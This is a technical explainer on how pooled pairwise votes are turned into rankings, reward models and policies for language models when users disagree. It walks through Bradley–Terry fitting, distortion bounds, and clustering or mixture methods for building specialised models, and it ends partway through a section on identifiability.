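# One aggregate preference model or several specialised ones for users who disagree

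## Pairwise votes, rankings and reward models

A preference model predicts which of two answers a person will like better. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these predictions to rank finished LLMs and to train new ones to give answers that people prefer. Both uses start with many human comparisons, and the usual method is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit one model to them.

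When users agree, pooling their preferences gives a model more data to fit. But suppose sixty users in a hundred want a short, direct reply to a question about a medicine, and forty want a long one that covers the exceptions. The provider can fit one model to all hundred, or keep two and send each user to the one that suits them. Disagreements like this are common. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) list safety versus creativity and formality versus warmth among the trade-offs users weigh differently. They argue that these differences can be too large for any single "quality" score to explain users' preferences.

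The *aggregate model* is the one a provider fits to everybody's comparisons. A *specialist* fits one group of users or one set of priorities, and a *portfolio* is a small set of specialists, each serving some of the users. A portfolio is much less tailored than personalisation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats personalisation as a separate problem, because predicting one person's tastes accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

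### How a vote comes about

Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects comparisons on a very large scale. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt, two anonymous LLMs answer it, and the site reveals their names only after the user votes for the better answer. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

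The site introduced in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks users to compare two replies instead of giving each a mark out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reasoned that strangers will not apply the same grading rubric, whereas anyone can pick the better of two replies. They also let users write their own prompts, so that the votes would cover whatever people chose to ask. Users who can't decide may continue the conversation, or press "tie" or "both are bad". By 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427 LLMs (Arena, 2026).

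Arena has changed its procedure in ways that matter for anyone who uses its votes to study disagreement. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the rankings also include votes from ordinary one-LLM chats that the site converts into battles. Those votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards LLMs from the company whose LLM had handled the earlier turns, so Arena added a correction for each bias to its statistical fit. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the ground that such votes are arbitrary, but some of them may not be. An anomaly test that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 compares a user's votes with past votes on the same pairs, and a test of that kind could flag users with sincere minority tastes as well as those who click at random.

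The release of Arena votes that Moondra, Lanka and colleagues analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) lists the time, language and type of task for each vote, but includes no voter identifier. A researcher who has only that release cannot group one person's votes to see what that person consistently likes.

### From votes to scores

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry (BT) model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It gives every item *a* a score s_a and derives the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores:

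P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero.

Arena publishes its scores on a stretched scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. In the November ranking Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. To use the formula, multiply the 26-point gap by ln(10)/400, which gives 0.150, and then 1/(1 + exp(−0.150)) is 0.537. The top LLM should therefore beat the tenth in about 54 votes out of 100. (The conversion is easy to get wrong. Moondra and colleagues translate a 50-point gap, the distance between first and fiftieth place in May 2026, into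 a win probability of 0.53. By their own definition of the scale it should be 0.57; the lower figure comes out if one uses *e* in place of 10 as the base. Either way the separation is weak.)

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all votes. With two items, this reproduces the win rate. If *a* beats *b* in 60 of 100 votes, the best gap between their scores is ln(60/40), or 0.405, and the formula returns 60%.

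With three or more items, the Bradley–Terry (BT) model constrains the win rates. If *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so the model predicts that *a* beats *c* in 69% of votes. If voters actually split evenly between *a* and *c*, no set of scores reproduces all three results, and the fit is a compromise. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a table of win rates among *n* items has n(n−1)/2 free entries, while the BT model has n−1 free scores. For Arena's 427 LLMs, the model represents 90,951 win rates with 426 free scores.

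Fitting the scores raises two practical problems. First, an item that has never lost gets an infinite score, because the likelihood keeps rising with the score. A penalty on extreme scores prevents this, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires at least 1,000 votes before an LLM enters the ranking. Second, the site shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so that frequent match-ups do not dominate the result.

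*Chatbot Arena* computes its error bars with a method that stays valid even when the Bradley-Terry (BT) model is false. A narrow interval therefore means only that the best-fitting score is estimated precisely, and voters may still disagree completely about the LLM. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that *Chatbot Arena* assumed one score per LLM without testing that assumption. The later paper finds departures from the one-score rule and lists differences between voters as a possible cause, but Arena's data cannot separate those differences from the effect of two similar answers meeting in a single vote.

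### From votes to a reward model

A ranking has one number for each LLM. Training needs a number for each *answer*, including answers nobody has voted on, and a reward model supplies it. The formula stays the same, with the fixed scores replaced by a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y:

P(y beats y′ on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

In the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) summarises, r is itself a language model that outputs a single number, read off at the last token (word fragment) of the response. Training minimises a loss, −log P(preferred response beats rejected response), totalled over a fixed set of comparisons. If the model currently scores the short reply about the medicine at 2.0 and the long one at 1.2, it predicts a 69% chance that a person picks the short one. A vote for the short reply then adds 0.37 to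 the loss and a vote for the long reply adds 1.17, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. The votes may come from people or from an LLM instructed to judge in their place.

The reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, but nothing about the user, so two people who type the same question get the same predicted scores, whatever they have preferred in the past. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying assumption that the people who label comparisons are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth. Besides generalising to new prompts and responses, the model must generalise from the sampled labellers to a wider population.

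### From a reward model to a policy

A *policy* is a language model seen as a rule for producing responses: for each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). Developers start from a reference model π_ref, usually one that has already learned from example answers, and adjust it so that its responses score well on the reward model. Pushing only for a high score is risky, because the reward model has errors and the policy may come to exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. So the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference:

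maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. (Halpern and colleagues write the penalty weight as 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means more drift.) If training reached the exact optimum, each response's new probability would be proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

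That exponential matters a good deal when users disagree. In the earlier example, sixty users want the short reply and forty want the long one. Assume that the reference model produces each reply half of the time. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly puts a gap of 0.405 between the two replies. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the short reply 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, so the forty users get the reply they wanted only about 2% of the time. The reward model recorded the split accurately, but the optimisation made the policy favour the majority almost every time. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that small gaps in reward can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

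Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this method from the same objective by substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the BT likelihood, so the method still relies on the BT assumption.

### What a provider can specialise

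A provider who decides against a single model still has to decide what there should be several of.

Rankings are the easiest to specialise. Specialising one means refitting the same few hundred scores to a subset of the votes, which changes the advice about which LLM to use but not the LLMs themselves. Arena already publishes some rankings by subject. Its ranking for software and IT services is fitted to 3,086,586 votes, and the leader is ahead by one point, compared with seven in the overall ranking (Arena, 2026). These rankings group votes by what people ask about, not by what they like, so two programmers with opposite tastes still share a ranking.

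A specialised reward model scores the same response differently for different users. A provider can use it to pick the best of several drafts from one shared policy, or to train a specialised policy. Specialised policies affect users most directly because they change the text users see, but each one has to be trained and kept running. The same votes can be used for all of these purposes, and Arena's *How It Works* tells users that the site shares some of their feedback with model developers.

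Evidence about one of these objects does not automatically apply to another. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can combine people's judgments in a reasonable way and still lead to a policy that does not, and the jump from 60% to 98% is a small example. A result about rankings applies even less directly, because it concerns a choice among existing LLMs.

A reward-model ensemble also uses several models, and is easy to confuse with a portfolio of specialised ones. Developers train the ensemble's members on the *same* pooled comparisons, often changing only the random starting point. They merge the members' scores into one reward, and lower it where the members disagree because they take the prediction to be unreliable. This disagreement is a sign of too little data or an unfamiliar response, and doesn't show which users want what. Moondra and colleagues draw a similar line between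 portfolios and ordinary ensembles, judging a portfolio by the error of the best member for each individual.

The other technique is a mixture over criteria. The reward model ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), predicts separate scores for 19 criteria such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then weights the scores, giving safety more weight for a prompt that could easily draw out something harmful than for a maths problem. But the weights depend on the prompt alone, so a response would still get the same score for the sixty as for the forty. Letting the weights depend on the user would be one way to build specialists.

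### Three numbers that trade off

Three numbers describe a portfolio: how many specialists it has, how large a prediction error still counts as good enough (the error threshold, λ), and what share of users or votes it covers at that threshold (its coverage). Moondra and colleagues point out that fixing two of them constrains the third. For example, a single model covers everyone only if its worst error on anyone is below the threshold. Having one model per vote trivially covers everyone but is useless.

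For the hundred users, the specialists' advantage over the aggregate model depends on the threshold λ. The error here is one minus the probability that a model gave to the user's choice. The aggregate model gives the short reply a probability of 0.6, so its error is 0.4 for sixty users and 0.6 for the other forty. It covers nobody when λ is 0.3, sixty users at 0.5 and all hundred at 0.6. Two specialists, each giving its own group's choice a probability of 0.9, cover everyone at any threshold down to 0.1, so their advantage ranges from all hundred users at 0.3 to none at 0.6. Coverage counts a user as reached if *any* specialist in the portfolio fits well enough, but it doesn't specify how the provider would find that specialist before the user has voted.

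## What one aggregate model learns when users disagree

The forty users who wanted the longer reply lost because there were fewer of them. A vote records which reply someone picked, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Suppose 60% of users favour reply X by a score gap of 2, 40% favour reply Y by a gap of 4, and each user votes according to the Bradley–Terry (BT) formula applied to their own scores.

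A user in the larger group picks X with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881. A user in the smaller group picks X with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), or 0.018. X's share of all the votes is therefore

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives X a lead of ln(0.536/0.464), about 0.14. But the average gap across users is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so on average users benefit more from Y.

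The two answers differ because the BT curve flattens out. Doubling a gap from 2 to 4 doubles the benefit but raises the chance of winning that user's vote only from 88% to 98%. Even if the smaller group favoured Y by a gap of 40, X would still win 52.8% of the votes. Training then makes the error bigger. If the reference model produces each reply half the time and the drift penalty is 0.1, a policy trained on the fitted lead gives X 81% of the time, while one trained on the average gap would give Y 98% of the time.

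### What the fit recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the usual BT loss is the same as minimising the average KL divergence between the share of votes the first response in each pair actually won and the share the model predicts. Pairs that appear more often get more weight. BT training therefore targets the vote share, not average benefit, and more votes would just bring the prediction for X closer to 53.6%.

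With three or more replies, one set of scores may not match all the vote shares, and mixing groups easily brings this about. Add a middling reply Z to the example:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 60% of users | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score for 40% of users | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average score | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

X beats Y with 53.6% of the votes, Y beats Z with 51.4%, and Z beats X with 51.4%. Each user's scores are consistent, but the pooled votes form a cycle, which no single set of scores can reproduce. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit ranks the replies X, Z, Y, the reverse of their order by average score.

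The fit also depends on which alternatives people see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that, given enough data, BT rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from the data set. Changing the alternatives can change this ranking even if everyone's preferences stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of three responses is best, and raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. In another, one group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium length. The medium summary ranks first, although it has the lowest average score of the three.

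To see how often this might happen outside constructed cases, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how groups of respondents would score the answer options. For 306 questions (20%), changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top option.

### Two populations with the same votes

A provider may not be able to tell from pooled votes whether users disagree in a way that specialised models could help with. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six LLMs, *a* to *f*, and two possible populations of users. Each string of letters below ranks the LLMs from best to worst.

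| Population | Users' rankings |
|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 60%: abcdef; 40%: fedcba |
| Profile 2 | 10% each: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both profiles, the LLM that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in each of the 15 pairs, so BT ranks the LLMs from *a* to *f* both times. Suppose each user tries the top three. In Profile 2, *a* is the favourite of 50% of users, *b* of 30% and *c* of 20%, so everybody finds their favourite. In Profile 1, 40% of users try only the three LLMs they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. *f* gets the same share of votes in both profiles, although it is the first choice of 40% of users in Profile 1 and everybody's fourth choice in Profile 2.

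Once the provider has pooled the votes, the data consist of 15 percentages, which are identical in the two profiles. Any statistical method that uses only those percentages must give both populations the same output, and collecting more votes would only make the percentages more precise. The provider therefore can't tell whether specialists are worth building. Two rankings would serve Profile 1 perfectly, whereas Profile 2 has ten different rankings and a shortlist that already suits everyone.

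A second vote from the same person would settle the matter. In Profile 1, everyone who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *f* to *b*. In Profile 2, nobody who prefers *f* to *a* prefers *f* to *b*. This is what makes the missing voter identifier in the Arena release such a loss. (Haghtalab and colleagues go on to design a leaderboard that uses several comparisons per user to give groups like the 40% a place near the top.)

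### The error that a single model cannot remove

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, put a lower limit on the loss of any single BT model when users fall into groups. They assume K hidden groups, each of which votes according to a BT model with its own reward function. They also assume that every group supplies at least some fixed share ρ of the votes on every prompt. Then the loss of a single BT model, whatever its reward function, is at least

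2ρK × (variance of the groups' win probabilities) + (randomness of the votes within groups)

The first term is the irreducible error. It is zero if all groups choose alike, and it grows as they diverge. The theorem as printed uses the variance of the groups' raw score gaps, which can't be right, because it would put the extra loss for X and Y at 14.4 or more when the whole loss is only 0.69. The bound holds if win probabilities are used instead. For X and Y, ρ is 0.4, K is 2, and the variance of the win probabilities 0.881 and 0.018 is 0.186, so the extra loss must be at least 0.30. The actual extra loss is 0.44.

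This extra loss is relative to a predictor that knows which group cast each vote. Without that knowledge, no predictor can do better than giving X a 53.6% chance, whether it contains one reward function or ten. So the extra loss in the theorem comes mostly from missing information about users, and much less from the BT formula being too simple. In the X, Y and Z example, forcing the circular votes into one set of scores adds about 0.001 to the average loss per vote, while not knowing the voter's group adds about 0.28. Training several reward models, as Shen and colleagues do, helps only if something about the user or the request shows which one to use.

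The bound also almost vanishes when one group is tiny, even if the model fits that group worst, because ρ can't exceed the smallest group's share. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate bound for each group. It shows that the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and the group's own is at least proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are, multiplied by one minus the group's share of the population. If two groups are equally distinctive, the guaranteed mismatch is larger for the smaller one.

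### Asking the same user again

A provider can estimate average benefit from repeated votes by each person, but not from a single vote each, however many people vote. Someone who picks X nine times out of ten has a gap of about 2.2 in X's favour. A provider who knows each user's gap can average the gaps instead of the votes.

Aiyer and Shao, in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (October 2026), worked out how many repeats this takes. In their set-up, a provider samples many users, each with a task, and collects *d* independent votes from each user on one pair of LLMs for that task. The aim is to rank the LLMs by average *utility*, a measure of benefit from 0 to 1. Aiyer and Shao prove that if the two closest LLMs differ by Δ in average utility, *d* has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), however many users the provider recruits, and that this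 is also enough.

The reason is that *d* votes per user do not determine the average utility gap. If a user picks the first LLM with probability p, the chance of any particular sequence of *d* votes is a polynomial in p of degree at most *d*. If two populations have the same average p, the same average p², and so on up to the *d*th power, every sequence of votes therefore has the same probability in both. But a user's utility gap is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so its average can differ between the two populations and even have opposite signs. The largest such difference shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, which is where the logarithm comes from.

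The obvious method is for the provider to estimate each user's gap by maximum likelihood, cap the estimates at the largest possible gap, and average them. This takes far more repeats, at least on the order of 1/Δ², because for users with extreme preferences the cap cuts off overestimates and leaves the underestimates. One of Aiyer and Shao's remedies is to score a user with *w* wins out of *d* as H(w) − H(d − w), where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With unlimited users, this rule still favours X over Y at eleven votes per user and switches to Y at twelve. Their randomised method uses only a few votes from most users. In one set of simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user per task, though some users had to give many more.

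The problem would be easier if a provider could assume only a few types of user. With two types, each pair has three unknowns, which are the win probability for each type and the share of users in the first type. Three repeats give three equations.

Arena's data are a long way from this. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 data set held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and Arena doesn't require users to judge the same pair twice on the same task. The result also depends on strong assumptions. Repeated votes must be independent, but a person who sees the same two replies again may just repeat their earlier answer. Everyone's votes must also follow their utilities equally closely, so a user who always picks the same reply is treated as caring a lot, though they might only be certain about something trivial.

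### The best case for a single policy

Shirali and colleagues mention two reasons a provider may still want one policy. The provider may not know a user's type when answering, and a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. The provider then has to decide what the policy should maximise.

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward across users. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of one user type's scores should not change the combined ranking. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, and weighting every user equally gives the average. In the X and Y example, Y has the higher average reward.

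The difficulty is that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous votes alone. Knowing which two votes came from the same person allows an approximate correction. For a pair of responses with average gap m and variance v across users,

vote share ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · v

where σ is the BT curve and σ″ its second derivative. Standard training in effect leaves out the second term. Pairs of votes from the same person allow a developer to estimate v and put that term back. The approximation is rough when users differ as much as they do over X and Y. There m is −0.4 and v is 8.64, so the formula gives X 61% of the votes. The true figure is 53.6%, and the first term alone gives 40%.

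Exact learning is possible if a representative of every user type labels every pair and only the pairs on which all the types agree are kept. Take two equally large types, one favouring X by 2 and the other favouring Y by 4. Both vote for X with probability 0.016 and both vote for Y with probability 0.117. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is −2, the sum of the two signed gaps, 2 and −4. But this method discards 87% of the labelled pairs, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss that trains the policy directly can use them.

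They tried the exact method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated user types, who wanted long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. A provider who does this builds specialised models first and then chooses to combine them.

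An earlier proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, aims to help the worst-off group instead. Chakraborty and colleagues were responding to the way pooled training can ignore a minority. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted brevity, and the trained model wrote very positive text with no regard for brevity. Their method first infers a reward function r_k for each hidden group k from the comparisons, by expectation–maximisation. It then trains one policy to

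maximise the smallest group average of r_k(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The method therefore needs a reward function for every group, with all the rewards on a common scale. If each group gives its less-liked reply a score of zero and we ignore the drift penalty, the max–min policy for X and Y gives X two thirds of the time, and both groups get an average score of 1.33. Adding 10 to both of the smaller group's scores changes nobody's votes, but it makes the larger group always the worse off, so the policy gives X every time. For this reason Shirali and colleagues reject max–min altogether. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the objective but normalises the rewards first. It also avoids further reinforcement learning by combining policies already trained for single objectives. It multiplies the policies' response probabilities, each raised to a power set by a small optimisation.

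The best single policy in this example, giving everyone Y, yields an average score of 1.6. Giving each group its favourite yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.2 higher. This difference stays the same whatever constants one adds to the scores.

### How much anonymous votes can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a single policy can do when the provider has only anonymous votes. They define a method's *distortion* as the average utility of the best possible single policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what one policy could give them. Utilities run from 0 to 1. A user for whom one response is better by u picks it with probability σ(b · u), where b measures how reliably votes follow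 utilities. (The paper writes β for b, but β is also the usual symbol for the drift penalty.)

If each user casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

This is 1.08 when b is 1, 2.07 when b is 4, and close to b/2 when b is large. The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. In an example with b at 4, about 2% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 98% give A 0 and every other response 0.01. Votes between any two responses then split evenly, so A can't be identified from the votes, even though its average utility is about twice that of any other response.

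One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It doesn't fit scores at all, and instead looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes. Gölz and colleagues show that BT-based training has weaker guarantees:

| Distortion for large b | Nash learning | BT-based training |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the reference model | about b/2 | between about b and b²/4 |
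| With a limit on drift | about b/2 | can grow exponentially with b, or have no bound at all |

The exponential case arises because a BT fit is most accurate on the pairs that appear most often. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve response C. The fit may then rank A and B in the wrong order, which does no harm as long as the policy can choose C. But if the reference model almost never produces C, the limit on drift keeps the policy from choosing it, and the policy has to choose between A and B using the wrong scores.

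Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Arena. In the worst case, its top-ranked LLM could have a lower average utility than another LLM by a factor of about b. They also worry that Arena shows new and highly ranked LLMs more often, which could widen the gap. The inverse weighting that Chiang and colleagues described should counteract this, though a score would still depend on which other LLMs are on the list.

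These are all worst cases, and ordinary disagreement can reduce average utility much less. With b at 4, the gaps of 2 and 4 in the X and Y example correspond to utility gaps of 0.5 and 1. The BT fit picks X, whose average utility is 0.3, when Y would give 0.4, so the ratio is 1.33. Distortion also compares a policy only with the best *single* policy, so even a method with a distortion of 1, which would choose Y here, would give 60% of users the reply they like less.

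### When one model is enough

An aggregate model does well when users agree on most pairs. Its loss is an average over the pairs that people compare, so disagreement on a few rare pairs adds little. Users can even disagree about lower-ranked responses, provided they share a favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for policies that no fixed alternative beats by much in head-to-head votes. Suppose b is 4 and giving everyone the best common response lowers average utility by 0.02 compared with giving each user their own favourite. The learned policy then loses at most about another 0.02, plus sampling error. The guarantee covers Nash learning but not training based on the Bradley-Terry model.

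Brodkey and colleagues also tested how much groups lose when a method ignores them, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. They measured distortion against the best fixed choice for each group. Nash learning without group information had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that group could have had 28% more utility. Their method, which uses each person's group memberships, reduced this to 1.08.

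Opposing tastes distort the fit less when preferences are weak, because the BT curve is nearly straight for small gaps. If the gaps in the X and Y example were a quarter as large, 60% of users would favour X by 0.5 and 40% would favour Y by 1. X would then get 48.1% of the votes, and the fit would correctly put Y ahead.

Users who differ only in the strength of their preferences are easier still to serve with one model. If everyone prefers X to Y, every user is more likely to pick X over any third response than to pick Y over it. A BT fit to the pooled votes will therefore also rank X above Y, as long as both face the same mix of alternatives. Suppose 60% of users favour X by 2 and the other 40% by 4. X gets 92.1% of the votes and a fitted lead of 2.46, somewhat below the average gap of 2.8, but a specialist for either group would also rank X above Y.

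## Building specialists from known groups and hidden types

A provider first builds a *candidate pool* of specialists, from which it later picks a small portfolio. Each candidate needs its own share of the votes, which can come from a group the provider has on record, a cluster of users who vote alike, or a hidden type that a statistical model infers. Recorded groups are easy to use but may have little to do with taste. Inferred groups follow taste more closely, but only if the votes contain enough information to tell the groups apart.

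### Splitting by recorded traits

The simplest way to split the votes is by a label that comes with each one, such as the language of the prompt, the type of task or the user's age. Moondra and colleagues built a pool of 389 rankings from Arena votes, which are labelled by language and task type. The provider can also use the label to choose a specialist, since it can read the label before answering.

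How much a split helps depends on how closely the label follows taste. Suppose half of the hundred users who disagree about the medicine question write in Spanish and half in English. If 35 of the Spanish writers and 25 of the English writers want the short reply, separate models predict 70% and 50%, while the aggregate model predicts 60% for everyone. Splitting by language lowers the average loss per vote from 0.673 to 0.652. If each user always votes the same way, a model that had each user's taste as an input could reduce the loss to zero, so the language split achieves only about 3% of the possible reduction.

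Combining several labels makes the groups more uniform but leaves less data for each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, use twelve demographic profiles from PERSONA, a data set of comparisons by synthetic users. The profiles cover two age ranges, two sexes and four races, and the 1,905 training comparisons come to about 159 per profile. (How much data a group needs before its own model is worth having is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

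A provider can also give a single model the group label as an input instead of splitting the data. Fang and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry (BT) models in which an item's score depends partly on features of the item and the occasion. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so a user's age matters only if it interacts with a feature of the response. For example, the bonus for length could rise with age. Most of Fang and colleagues' survey leaves out differences between judges because much of the statistical theory is still missing.

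### Clustering users by their votes

If the provider knows which votes came from the same person, it can group people by how they vote. The most direct way would be to fit a reward model to each user and look for similar ones, but most users cast too few votes for that. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, shrink the problem by having all users share one set of features. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual recipe for training on votes.) A function ψ turns each response into a short list of numbers, and user i's reward is a weighted sum of them:

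r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y)

Only the weights θ_i are specific to each user. Suppose there are 500 users and ψ is a linear map that reduces 1,000 raw features to 10. Separate models on the raw features would have 500,000 weights to fit. Sharing ψ reduces this to 15,000, with 10,000 for the map and 10 for each user.

Park and colleagues then replace the users' individual weights with K sets, one for each cluster. They choose the sets to maximise

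the sum over users of [the largest log-probability that any cluster's reward model gives to that user's votes]

The provider assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model makes their votes most probable, and trains one policy per cluster. With five clusters, the example needs only 50 weights in addition to the shared map.

Using more clusters reduces the mismatch between each user and the rest of their cluster but increases the sampling error. Park and colleagues bound the loss from clustering by the sum of these two terms, where the sampling error grows roughly with √(K/n) for K clusters and n votes per user. By this bound, doubling the number of clusters takes about twice as many votes per user to keep the sampling error the same. Because this is only an upper bound, a provider can't use it to determine how many clusters to use.

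Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly apply the same rule, assigning each user to the best-fitting cluster and then refitting each cluster's reward model to its members' votes. To test the method, they had GPT-4 play 60 users, 30 from each of two groups with opposing tastes. After four rounds, it had sorted every user correctly. A single reward model trained on ten users from the first group for every one from the second agreed with 72% of the larger group's votes but only 42% of the smaller group's, so there was a lot to gain from separating them. But the test was easy, because the two groups had opposite instructions and the researchers told the algorithm that there were two.

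### Giving each user a probability of each type

Assigning a user to a single cluster discards any uncertainty about where they belong. Expectation–maximisation (EM) keeps that uncertainty by giving each user a probability of belonging to each hidden type.

Suppose there are two types, each with a provisional reward model, and a user casts three votes. The model for type 1 gives the user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model for type 2 gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives joint probabilities of 0.192 under type 1 and 0.108 under type 2. If both types are equally common, the user's probability of being type 1 is

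0.192 / (0.192 + 0.108) = 0.64

In general, each joint probability is first multiplied by the type's estimated share of users. If only 20% of users are type 1, this user has a 31% chance of being type 1 after the same three votes.

The second step refits each type's model, using these probabilities as weights. The user's votes have a weight of 0.64 in type 1's model and 0.36 in type 2's. Suppose only one other user voted on the first pair, made the opposite choice, and is 20% likely to be type 1. If the pair shares no items with other pairs, type 1's new probability for the first user's choice is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.20), or 76%. For type 2 it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.80), or 31%. Each type's share of users becomes the average of the users' probabilities for that type. With only these two users, type 1's share would be 42%. For a neural reward model, the refit is ordinary training with each vote's loss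 multiplied by its weight. The two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

A full round of EM never makes the recorded votes less probable, but it can settle on a poor solution, so people commonly run it from several starting points. The types also need to start with different models. If both start with the same one, every user is equally likely to be either type, both refits use the same weights, and the types never separate.

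It matters a lot that the three votes came from one person. If they were treated separately, they would have a 73%, a 60% and a 31% chance of coming from type 1, so two would count mostly toward type 1 and the third mostly toward type 2. Grouping them gives a single estimate of the user's type, which further votes can sharpen. If every further set of three votes favours type 1 by the same ratio, the probability of type 1 reaches 76% after six votes and 91% after twelve.

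### When votes cannot reveal the types

EM always returns some set of types, even if a completely different set would fit the votes just as well. Statisticians call a mixture model *identifiable* if no two different mixtures produce the same data. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of BT models as "notoriously difficult to analyze", and much of the difficulty concerns identifiability.

The clearest results concern the Plackett–Luce model, which extends BT from pairs to longer rankings. Each item has a strength, exp(s), and its chance of coming first is its strength divided by the total. The same rule then fills each later place from the items that are left. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking ABC has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

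Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that if k types of user each rank the same m items in full, the mixture is not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. For two types, three items are therefore too few. Their construction yields examples like this one, in which everybody is indifferent between B and C, and the types differ only in how often they put A first:

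| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% of users, who put A first 40% of the time | 30% of users, who put A first 80% of the time |
| Population 2 | 20% of users, who put A first 20% of the time | 80% of users, who put A first 60% of the time |

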